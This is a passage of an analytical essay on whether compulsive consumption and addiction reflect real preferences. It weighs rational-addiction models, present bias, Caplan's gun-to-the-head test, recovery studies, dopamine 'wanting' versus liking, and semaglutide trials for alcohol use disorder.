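The charge applies less clearly to Bernheim and Rangel, who allow that a person may have no consistent preference. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden says that it does not apply to the first half of their method, and he withdraws his description of that half as "rather unhelpful". He still objects to the way they exclude choices. Bernheim replies that they correct only errors of fact or logic, not people's judgements about what matters. Sugden accepts this in simple cases. For example, if Norma picks a yellow box because she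 misremembers that it contains bananas, and would have picked the red one if she had looked inside both, the red box is better for her.

His harder case comes from an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues. Participants valued the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payment and the other the rate of return. For example, $100 growing at 6 per cent a year for twelve years comes to about $201. If Norma doesn't understand compound interest and values the investment less when she hears only the rate, the researchers treat the value she gives when told the payment as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages and that neither is more correct. He also doubts that Norma, who has no training in finance, first estimates a sum and then decides how much it is worth to wait for it. If she doesn't, she has no separate factual belief to correct.

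Sugden may be right about how Norma reasons, but we can check whether she made an error of fact simply by telling her that 6 per cent for twelve years means $201. If she says "I thought it would be much less", she has identified the mistake herself. If she says that she knew the sum and just finds percentages uninspiring, her low valuation should stand. The same check works for the woman with the phone. Looking at the clock can show her that the forecast "I'll stop after this one" was wrong, but it can't refute "I'd rather be tired tomorrow than miss this", which is a judgement about what matters.

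Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel by treating preferences as conclusions people draw from more basic attitudes, so that a person's preference can be mistaken by her own standards. Sugden replies that the basic attitudes may shift with the situation as much as the preferences do. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that economists can make sense of correcting preferences without an inner agent if they appeal to structural rationality (how a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). That may answer the psychological objection. But the woman could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either the resolution or the videos, so coherence alone does not decide which judgement she should keep.

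### Observers and the "true self"

When people decide which of someone's judgements to disregard, they may rely on their impression of what that person is really like. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested such impressions in three studies published in 2014. In the first, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. The second showed that participants' answers also depended on their own moral values.

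In the third study, participants read about a man called Mark. In one version, he is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other, he believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Participants' judgements about Mark's true self tended to follow their own politics, rather than consistently favouring his belief or his feeling. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to place his true self on the side that accepts homosexuality, whether that side was his feeling or his belief.

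Knobe thinks this is part of a wider habit. Readers who find one valuable idea in an otherwise pointless academic paper tend to see that idea as what the paper is really about, and people asked what the United States is "really all about" tend to think of its good points.

These studies show how observers attribute a true self, not whether Mark has one. But they are a reason to be careful about claiming to know what another person really wants, because a claim that feels like insight may mostly reflect the observer's own values. An official who despises short videos may find it obvious that the woman is herself at eight in the morning, while one who thinks people work too much may find it equally obvious that she is herself at midnight.

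An observer can check for this by imagining that she does something different at night, with everything else the same. Suppose she resolves every morning to read one chapter of a great novel that night, reads for two hours instead, and is exhausted at work the next day. If the observer now wants to respect her midnight choice, the time of night, the broken resolution and the exhaustion were not his real reasons for dismissing her choice to watch videos. He may still have a good argument that novels are better for her than videos, but he would have to defend it as his own view of what is good for her.

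## Is compulsive consumption a choice?

Compulsive consumption is repeated use that persists against a person's own plans or despite drawbacks she acknowledges. This definition leaves open whether she could stop, although the word "compulsive" suggests that she can't. Some economists think that even heavy drinkers and heroin users are doing what they most want to do, given what they would have to endure or give up to stop.

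### Rational addiction

The strongest version of this view comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They argue that addicts usually have stable preferences, look ahead, and follow a consistent plan. In their model, a person's satisfaction at each moment depends on her drug use c, her other consumption y, and a stock S that her past use has built up:

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)], where dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t).

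Each dose adds to the stock, and the effects of old doses wear off at the rate δ. If the drug is harmful, a larger stock makes her worse off, since it damages her health or earnings and makes a given dose less satisfying. But it also makes an extra dose worth more to her. She foresees both effects, so she counts the future harm from a dose as well as the money she pays for it. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later. By this definition people can also become addicted to jogging or religion, where the stock does them good.

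A strong link between past and present use creates a tipping point. A person whose stock of past use is above it uses more and more, perhaps until she settles at a high level, while a person below it drifts towards abstinence. This would explain why few people smoke just a little. It would also explain why people with strong addictions quit abruptly, since each dose they took while tapering off would make the next more attractive. A temporary shock can push someone past the tipping point. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of war and stays addicted when the stress ends.

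In the model, addicts can be miserable. A man who drinks because his marriage has ended may be unhappy, but he would be unhappier if someone took the drink away. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks. This explanation fits a smoker who is still looking for a bearable method better than one who settles on a method every Sunday and abandons it every Monday, having learned nothing new about it in between.

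If the model is right, a smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year should cut down immediately, because she expects to smoke less then and a habit built up now will be worth less to her. A smoker who ignores the future would not cut down until the price rose. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated that a 10 per cent price rise lasting one period reduces smoking by 3 per cent in that period and by about 0.7 per cent in the period before.

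That second figure depends on smokers knowing about price rises well in advance. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found that American states enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect. They also suspected that states where smoking was already falling had raised their taxes, which would make future prices appear to affect present smoking. So they looked at the months after a tax rise was enacted but before it took effect. Sales figures are a poor guide to smoking in those months because people may stock up, so they also used birth records, which from 1989 included how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell after the announcement, before anyone paid the higher price. Pregnant women are not typical smokers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers ignore the future.

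Smokers also responded to news about the health risks. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person was 34 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, even though smoking-related diseases were decades away for them.

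### Present bias

A person can look ahead without sticking to her plans. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 6 when she smokes it and harm worth 10 later, and she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. On Monday she considers whether to smoke on Tuesday. Both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and decides against it. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and smokes. She has learned nothing new about cigarettes, and on Tuesday evening she will again decide not to smoke the next day.

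This is present bias, and the psychologist George Ainslie did much to establish it in work published from 1975 onwards. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, gives an example with money. Most people would rather have $105 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but almost everyone would rather have $100 today than $105 tomorrow. If people discounted the future by the same percentage every day, whichever sum they preferred a month ahead would still be the one they preferred on the day. Ainslie proposed that the value of a reward instead falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In 1997 the economist David Laibson adopted a simpler formula that is easier to use in economic models:

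U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is what the person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she gets in later periods. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and is unrelated here to the rate at which old doses wear off. The factor β is the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. In the cigarette example, β is ½ and δ is 1.

A smoker with present bias can respond to an announced tax much as a rational addict does. Suppose smoking this year is worth 2 to each of two people, after they have paid for the cigarettes. If they smoke this year, they will have a habit next year, when smoking will be worth 1 and going without will be worth −6 because of withdrawal. Someone who doesn't smoke this year will have no reason to start next year. Now suppose the government announces a tax that will lower the value of next year's smoking by 6.

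| Plan | Consistent smoker, before and after the announcement | Smoker who halves next year, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke in both years | 3, then −3 | 2.5, then −0.5 |
| Smoke this year and quit next year | −4, then −4 | −1, then −1 |
| Don't smoke | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Both people smoke before the announcement and stop after it, although this year's price hasn't changed. Gruber and Köszegi built Laibson's formula into Becker and Murphy's model and found that future prices matter in such similar ways with and without it that their data couldn't separate the two versions. Piccoli and Tiezzi likewise note that economists cannot measure short-run and long-run discounting separately with the standard equation for estimating demand for addictive goods.

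Smokers' own well-being may be more informative. A higher price makes a consistent planner worse off, but someone with present bias may benefit if it helps her carry out her plan to abstain. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015) reports some British evidence that tobacco taxes benefit smokers themselves. If they do, this counts against Becker and Murphy's model, but it doesn't prove present bias, because smokers may instead have overestimated how bad life without cigarettes would be.

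The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, doubts that this kind of inner conflict matters much in practice. If it did, he says, stickK.com would be a technology giant. The site lets people put up money that they lose if they break a resolution. But people buy protection against their future choices only if they expect to choose badly. Gruber and Köszegi think that smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit. A smoker who is sure she will quit tomorrow has no reason to risk money to make herself do it.

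### The gun-to-the-head test

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, uses the distinction in consumer theory between preferences and constraints. The man in the sports-car joke lacked the money, which is a constraint. If he could have afforded the car but had bought something else, that would have shown a preference. Caplan thinks physical illnesses mostly constrain what people can do, whereas alcoholism is "an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods". He suggests that drinkers who say they regret their drinking and want to change may say so because it protects them from blame and punishment.

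For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a threat would make someone behave differently, she could have done so all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man can't walk even at gunpoint, but most alcoholics would put down the glass. If the threat fails, Caplan concludes that the person very probably faces a real constraint.

In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that many physical illnesses would count as preferences on this test. His example is shingles, which can make people itch so badly that they scratch in public. They would sit on their hands if someone held a gun to their head, yet nobody thinks they merely have a taste for scratching. Likewise, a person with a migraine could go to a loud party to save her life. These conditions are bad because of how they feel, but the test detects only what people do.

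The line between preferences and constraints is also blurred. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines a runner who is exhausted after five kilometres. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs a sixth, then a seventh, and he manages both. When the demon also threatens his family and offers him a million dollars, he reaches 7.1 kilometres but collapses before 7.2. His exhaustion worsened steadily throughout, so it would be odd to say that he merely preferred to stop until he reached 7.1 kilometres and then suddenly became constrained.

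Caplan accepts that there are borderline cases but thinks they are few. He is right that "I can't" is often a polite way to say "I don't want to", as when someone turns down a party invitation. But his suspicion about drinkers' regrets doesn't fit everyone. Alexander, in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, describes a man who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk after one terrible day, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. Three years of meetings would be an absurd amount of effort just to disguise a preference for drink. Caplan replies that remorse doesn't show illness, since Judas also felt remorse after betraying Jesus. That may be so, but if the man's remorse is sincere, he doesn't endorse his drinking, whether or not he is ill.

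Alexander calls the desires people want to have "goals" and those they would rather not have "urges". He scores a drinker's motives and assumes that the stronger side always wins. The man's goal of working and caring for his family scores 100, and his urge to drink scores 200. Medication takes 20 off the urge. A sober group of friends, therapy, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 deposit that he forfeits if he drinks, and a book about self-control add 90 to the goal. The goal is now stronger than the urge, at 190 to 180, so he stays sober. A few months later a friend dies, which adds 20 to the urge, and he stops going to meetings, which takes 20 off the goal. The urge is now stronger, at 200 to 170, and he drinks again.

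The scores are invented, so they are not evidence that people work this way. But they show why the gun test tells us little about whether this man can stop for the reasons he has in everyday life. In another example, Alexander scores the fear of death at 9,999, which would have kept the man sober throughout. Similarly, some people with Tourette's syndrome can suppress their tics in extraordinary circumstances. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a surgeon who never had tics while operating, but few people would conclude that he chose to have them at home.

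Caplan reasonably objects to Alexander's distinction on the grounds that people reject many desires that aren't symptoms of anything. He bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill to change their attraction. Alexander admits that his model doesn't neatly separate illnesses from other unwelcome urges. But the distinction is still useful for judging whether people endorse their urges, which doesn't require a theory of illness. Two drinkers with the same scores would both pass the gun test even if only one of them was glad of the urge, just as the two smokers made the same purchases.

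### Vouchers, surveys and veterans

Caplan's better evidence is that many heavy users respond to incentives much milder than a gun. In a treatment called contingency management, patients earn vouchers or prizes when urine tests show that they haven't used a drug. In a trial published in 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues randomly assigned 40 people dependent on cocaine to counselling alone or counselling with vouchers. The value of the vouchers rose with each consecutive clean sample and returned to its starting level after a positive one. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment and the average period of continuous abstinence was 11.7 weeks, compared with 40 per cent and 6 weeks in the group that received only counselling.

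A reflex would not respond to vouchers, so cocaine use in these patients was at least partly under their control. But even with vouchers, the average run of abstinence was less than half the length of the programme. Caplan writes that a high percentage of heavy users will stop completely for a moderate price, which is more than this trial shows. The urine tests also don't show what the patients thought of their cocaine use. They had come for treatment, so many probably wanted to stop already, and the vouchers may have helped by rewarding abstinence immediately. But a patient who was happy with cocaine and wanted the vouchers more would have produced the same clean samples.

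Most people who become dependent on drugs eventually stop, though few are paid to abstain. The psychologist Gene Heyman points to three large American surveys of the general population, which together included about 2,700 people who had at some time been dependent on an illegal drug. Most had not met the criteria for dependence for at least a year. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from the largest of these surveys that half of the people dependent on cocaine recovered within about five years, compared with about 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Most people who become dependent never seek treatment, and those who do are more likely to have other psychiatric disorders, so doctors in clinics see people whose dependence is unusually persistent.

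Surveys may miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead. Heyman calculated that they would have to miss about 20 million addicts for most addicts to still be addicted in their mid-forties, which isn't plausible. He also found that roughly the same proportion of people who were still dependent recovered each year, however long they had been dependent. If drug use steadily destroyed the ability to stop, that proportion should fall over time. But recovery times varied a lot, and about a quarter of people dependent on cocaine stayed dependent for ten years or more. "Recovered" also means only that people no longer met the criteria for dependence, and some may still have been using.

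Drug use changes when people's circumstances do, and former users describe practical and moral reasons for stopping. Both are better evidence of choice than recovery alone, which doesn't prove choice, since people also recover from flu. Some former users told interviewers that they hadn't been brought up to be bad parents, or weren't born to be addicts. Others said they could no longer afford both drugs and groceries. All of these people may have made a choice, but the first group objected to the life they were leading, while someone in the second might have happily continued if drugs had been cheaper.

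American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam went through an unusually sudden change of circumstances when they came home. Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 men who had returned in 1971, many of whom had tested positive for drugs as they left. In the general sample, about one soldier in five said he had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. Only 5 per cent of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of their return, and 12 per cent within three years. About half of the addicted men used heroin again after their return, so most of those who did were not addicted again.

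This is hard to reconcile with the belief that heroin permanently removes the ability to refrain. But the men had left behind the war, their fellow users and a cheap supply, so the study doesn't show how many could have stopped in Vietnam. Becker and Murphy point out that some also switched to alcohol. Quitting at home also doesn't show what a man thought of his earlier use. He may have condemned it, or he may have thought it a sensible way to get through a war.

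### What kind of failure is it?

Philosophers disagree about what happens when someone uses a drug against her own plans. Harry Frankfurt assumed that his unwilling addict's craving was irresistible. Some officials who defend the view that addiction is a brain disease also say that drugs take away free will. Few people in the studies above fit that description all the time. An irresistible craving could still explain particular lapses, because a person may be able to resist on nine days and not on the tenth.

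Neil Levy suggests instead that the craving changes the person's judgement. When she decides to use, she believes that using is best, and an hour later she no longer does. On this view, she has lost the ability to keep to one judgement over time. Richard Holton also thinks that temptation shifts people's judgement, but he gives more weight to resolutions, which are intentions people form because they expect to be tempted. In his view, someone shows weakness of will when she reopens a resolution too readily. To keep a resolution not to drink, she may need to avoid reconsidering it, because if she does, she is likely to conclude that drinking is a good idea.

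A study of smokers shows how one might look for such shifts. Saul Shiffman and colleagues (1997) had 240 people who were trying to quit record their urge to smoke several times a day on an electronic diary. On average, the urge was lower from the first day of abstinence, and it differed little between people who later relapsed and those who didn't. But on the morning of a relapse it was higher than on previous mornings. The rising urge may have led people to smoke, or they may have already half decided to smoke and begun to look forward to it. Participants recorded how much they wanted a cigarette, but not whether they thought it was worth having, so the diaries can't show whether their judgement had changed.

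Heyman argues that people who can reduce their cravings in this way could pass Frankfurt's test of free will, since they can make their desires match the ones they want to have. The evidence shows at most that they have this ability. Craving may fall just because no drug is available, even in people who would gladly have the craving back if they could have the drug too.

Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked in a clinic, asks what the drug does for the person. It may relieve pain or loneliness in a life that offers little else, so that stopping would leave the person worse off for a long time. The title of Pickard's *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) comes from experiments in which isolated rats could do little except press a lever for the drug. The Society of Addiction Psychology, introducing an interview with her (*What would you do alone in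 a cage with nothing but cocaine?*, 2026), notes that rats respond differently when they have alternatives or company. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, Pickard doesn't think any single theory explains every addiction.

Pickard adds in her book that being an addict can be a valued identity. If a person's friends and daily routine all involve drugs, stopping may leave her unsure who she is. Pickard cites an informal study in which the psychologist Robert West asked smokers who had quit that week whether they saw themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers, and half of these were still abstinent six months later. Everyone who had said "smoker" was smoking again. Pickard infers that thinking of oneself as an ex-smoker helps one become one. But the people who called themselves ex-smokers may already have been more determined or less dependent. An experiment that encouraged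 a random half of quitters to adopt the label would be a better test.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu think addiction may involve no special failure that needs explaining. They hold that addictive desires are strong desires for pleasure, like a strong appetite for sugary food, and that we cannot tell from outside whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. Caplan reaches a similar conclusion about preferences, but their argument doesn't depend on his claim that drinkers' regrets are mostly excuses. Their view makes it important to know what addicts say when they have nothing to gain by sounding sorry.

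Evidence of the following kinds would help to decide between the four diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Irresistible desire | At the moment of craving, people fail to abstain even for large, immediate rewards they want | Modest rewards work at that moment |
| Shifting judgement | People's ratings of whether the drug is worth it rise just before they use it and fall soon afterwards | They use it while still saying that it isn't worth it |
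| Use that serves a purpose | Use falls when people get pain relief, company or work, with the drug as cheap and available as before | Use continues once they have other ways to meet the need |
| Ordinary strong preference | People rate the drug as worth its costs both during cravings and between them, even in private | They privately reject it between cravings and pay to make it harder to get |

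The fact that people abstain when paid counts against only the first of these diagnoses, because they would do so if any of the others were right. The right diagnosis may also vary from person to person, or from night to night for the same person.

The woman with the phone could fit any of the last three. Her judgement may shift at midnight and shift back by breakfast. But the videos may also serve a purpose, since she has no other time to herself. That explanation would be much more plausible if she stopped watching late at night once she had two free hours after dinner. If she spent those hours watching videos and still stayed up, it would be less plausible, and she would have to consider whether she likes the videos more than she admits.

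## Can the brain drive a person towards what they neither like nor value?

The woman with the phone might also like the videos less than two hours of watching suggests, although people often assume that anything somebody returns to every night must give her pleasure. Most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer think that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, is the source of pleasure, though popular articles describe it that way.

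### Prediction errors

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded single dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. When a drop arrived unexpectedly, the cells fired in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice, which presumably tasted as good as before. If the light came on and no juice followed, the cells fired less at the moment the juice was due.

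This pattern matches a quantity that learning theorists call the reward prediction error. In a simple form that ignores delay,

E = r + V(after) − V(before).

Here r is the reward that arrives at a given moment, and V is the further reward the animal expects, just after that moment and just before it. If the juice is worth 10, it produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 in an untrained monkey, which expects nothing. In a trained monkey, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 10, so the error is 10 at the light and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The monkey learns by shifting its expectation by a fraction of each error. If the fraction is a half, the expectation rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and learning slows as the juice becomes less surprising.

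Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically. In 2004 David Redish proposed that they might therefore produce a prediction error that learning cannot cancel, so that the brain would value the drug more after every dose, however disappointing the dose was. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this on rats in 2007. If cocaine always counts as better than expected, rats should learn to value any new signal that accompanies it, even when an older signal already predicts the drug. The rats learned little about the new signal, just as rats do when the reward is food. This result is evidence against the simple form of Redish's proposal, but not against the idea that dopamine cells signal prediction errors.

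### A pull without pleasure

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offer a different account of what drugs do. They distinguish liking, the pleasure of receiving a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. They keep the quotation marks because "wanting" in their sense needs no conscious goal, unlike wanting to learn Italian. They argue that dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking.

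Researchers study liking in animals, which can't describe it, by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to control movement and motivation. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do, and they could still learn to dislike a taste. Evidently, they hadn't lost interest in food because they had stopped enjoying it. This alone doesn't show that they had lost motivation, since rats without dopamine also have trouble moving.

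In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. The mice left the start of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, stopped less often and went more directly to a sweet reward at the end. But they licked their lips no more than ordinary mice did when they tasted sugar, so they apparently liked it no better even though they worked harder for it.

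A signal's pull can also change before the animal has had any pleasure to learn from. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, a painfully salty solution would squirt into their mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they hadn't yet tasted salt in this new state. If the lever's attraction had depended only on a running total of past prediction errors, they should still have avoided it. The experiment shows that the brain can recalculate a signal's pull from the body's present condition. It does not show "wanting" without liking, because rats that need salt also enjoy it.

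Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment that separates wanting from liking. Rats that touched a rod got a mildly painful shock, and normal rats avoided the rod after one or two shocks. But when researchers stimulated part of the amygdala each time rats met the rod, the rats kept returning to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. This region can activate the dopamine system. The stimulation didn't make the shocks any less unpleasant. Because the researchers created this attachment artificially, the experiment shows only that a brain can be made to pursue what hurts, not how often this happens to people.

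The theory of addiction combines the separation of "wanting" from liking with sensitisation. In vulnerable individuals, repeated intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to things associated with it, such as a lighter or a particular street corner. This effect can last for years after the person stops using. Liking need not increase as wanting does. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So a typical person with the disorder probably enjoys drinking as much as ever but wants it far more than the enjoyment would explain. People who seek a drug they don't enjoy at all seem to be rare.

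Withdrawal and habit, two older explanations, each account for part of addiction. If people took drugs only to escape withdrawal, they wouldn't relapse after it had passed, but many relapse months later. Habit explains some lapses better. Robinson and Berridge quote a smoker who was telling a visitor how well eating an apple kept him from smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. But habit alone can't explain how people find money, a dealer and an excuse for their family every day, since they have to solve a new problem each time. The woman who picks up her phone without noticing may be more like the smoker than like these people.

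### Choices people don't recognise

A study of cocaine users offers evidence that humans can be drawn to something that gives them no pleasure. The users could press either of two buttons for injections. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to raise their heart rate or produce any feeling they could report. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who saw only their choices would have inferred a preference that the users sincerely denied. But pressing a button takes almost no effort, so a very faint attraction could have been enough to produce the difference. The study doesn't show that people ruin their lives for a drug they can't feel.

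The evidence from Parkinson's disease involves much larger stakes. The disease destroys dopamine cells, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one impulse control disorder. About 5 per cent had a gambling problem, 5.7 per cent bought compulsively, 4.3 per cent binged on food and 3.5 per cent had compulsive sexual behaviour. Among patients taking agonists, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9 per cent of the rest.

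A single survey misses people whose problems have ended or haven't begun. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients in France and estimated that about 46 per cent would develop such a disorder within five years. The figure was about 52 per cent for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent for those who never had. Age may explain part of this difference, because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to gamble anyway. But the disorders gradually cleared up in many patients who stopped taking the drugs, and according to Robinson and Berridge, unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have these problems. This evidence strongly suggests that the drugs cause many of the urges.

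This resembles the imagined drug discussed earlier, which gives a man a craving and makes him glad of it, but these studies counted behaviour and didn't ask whether patients approved of it. A patient may be horrified to find himself at a slot machine, or he may say that he has finally learned to have fun. Agonists may also make people worse at learning from their losses, so a patient who gambles could be misjudging his chances rather than acting on an urge alone. Some patients also take far more of their dopamine medication than their doctors prescribe, and visit several neurologists to get it. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't necessarily like the medication more than other patients do, which is the clearest sign in this group that "wanting" has increased more than liking.

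### A drug that reduces the craving

Drugs may be able to remove urges as well as create them. Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Some patients who took it noticed that they had lost interest in alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used a drug of this kind. Nearly half of those who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey can't show that the drugs caused this, since people trying to lose weight have other reasons to drink less.

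Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 48 people to weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Craving and the number of drinks on drinking days fell more in the semaglutide group. That group drank on as many days as before, and the drug had no clear effect on their average number of drinks per calendar day. In a laboratory session, participants could have their favourite drink at once or earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes. Those on semaglutide were no more likely to turn the drink down and didn't wait any longer, but they drank less once they began, though only 25 people provided data for this last comparison. These results are what one would expect if people start drinking for company or out of routine, and craving has more influence on whether they keep drinking.

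Larger trials since then have given mixed results. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial among people seeking treatment in which semaglutide didn't meet its main goal. Participants drank about as often, and their craving in the laboratory didn't disappear, but they had fewer days of heavy drinking. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 patients who also had obesity and had sought treatment, all of whom were offered therapy as well. According to NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking*, heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 per cent over 26 weeks with semaglutide, a reduction 13.7 per cent greater than with the placebo. Much of the improvement therefore also occurred in the placebo group.

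For most patients in the trial by Klausen and colleagues, the drug seems to have restored their own will rather than given them a different one. They had gone to a clinic because they wanted to drink less, and the drug weakened the desire they were fighting. In Frankfurt's terms, it helped them act on the desire they had sided with. They also chose the treatment knowing what it was for, unlike Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed to replace her values.

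Hendershot and colleagues, by contrast, excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down. Some of their participants may have wished for less craving without doing anything about it. Others may have been content with their craving, like Frankfurt's willing addict. The drug may have made these participants healthier, but it changed a desire they didn't object to, so there was no suppressed will for it to restore.

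How the drug works also matters. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists three possibilities: a direct effect on the brain's reward system, a consequence of losing weight, and aversion caused by the treatment. A drug that reduces craving removes a pressure on the drinker, whereas one that makes alcohol sickening adds a new pressure and may stop her from enjoying the glass of wine at a wedding that she never wanted to give up. She could be pleased with the result in either case, but it is less natural to say that the sickening drug has set her free to do what she values.

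As with the patients who had brain stimulation, her approval would mean more if she held to it both during the treatment and after the craving returned. The medical news outlet AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers in the 108-patient trial collected no data on drinking after the trial ended, so we can't use it to find out whether such approval lasts.

### Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode

Economists have used this research to argue that some choices should not count as evidence of what people prefer. In a 2004 model, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suppose that a drug user has stable preferences and begins each day in a "cold" mode, in which he acts on them. He decides how to spend the day, knowing that cues such as the smell of a bar may push him into a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug whether he prefers to or not. He also knows that past use makes the hot mode more likely.

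The full model covers many days, but a single evening with invented numbers is enough to show how it works. A man enjoys the company at his pub, which is worth 3 to him. A night's drinking would give him pleasure worth 2 but do him 10 worth of harm later, so it leaves him worse off by 8. If p is the chance that he enters the hot mode, an evening of trying not to drink is worth its other benefits minus 8p. An evening at a clinic, where he can't drink, is a nuisance worth −1 to him.

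| Plan | Chance of hot mode, early on | Value | Chance of hot mode, after years of drinking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the pub and try not to drink | 25% | 3 − 2 = 1 | 75% | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Stay at home | 5% | −0.4 | 25% | −2 |
| Go to the clinic | 0% | −1 | 0% | −1 |

Early on, a drinker goes to the pub because the company is worth the risk of getting drunk. He gets drunk on about one visit in four, and on those nights he drinks against his preferences, although going to the pub was a sensible choice. After years of drinking he checks into a clinic, though his preferences haven't changed. In Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction, he would plan every drink, whereas in this example his planning takes account of drinks he would rather not have.

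His trips to the pub and the clinic, then, show what he wants, but his drinking in the hot mode does not. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe this as applying revealed preference selectively. They admit that his choices alone could never prove them right, because one can explain any record of choices by supposing that tastes depend on the situation. He may simply prefer beer when he can smell it. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation even implies that he approves of the drink once the temptation is in front of him. Bernheim and Rangel say that economists need evidence about how the brain produces decisions in order to choose between these accounts. They want a high standard of proof, since governments could otherwise dismiss people's choices of religion or sexual partner as malfunctions.

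The brain evidence doesn't fit Bernheim and Rangel's argument neatly. They treat the hot mode as a mistake because they believe that drugs distort an automatic system for forecasting rewards. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, however, the pull is not a forecast of pleasure. A user may correctly expect little enjoyment from the next dose and take it anyway. This looks like the clearest case of a person driven against his preferences, but he has misunderstood nothing, so his choice would stand under the standard Bernheim sets in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). Overruling it would require accepting that a decision can go wrong without a false belief, which brings back the dispute over whose judgement counts.

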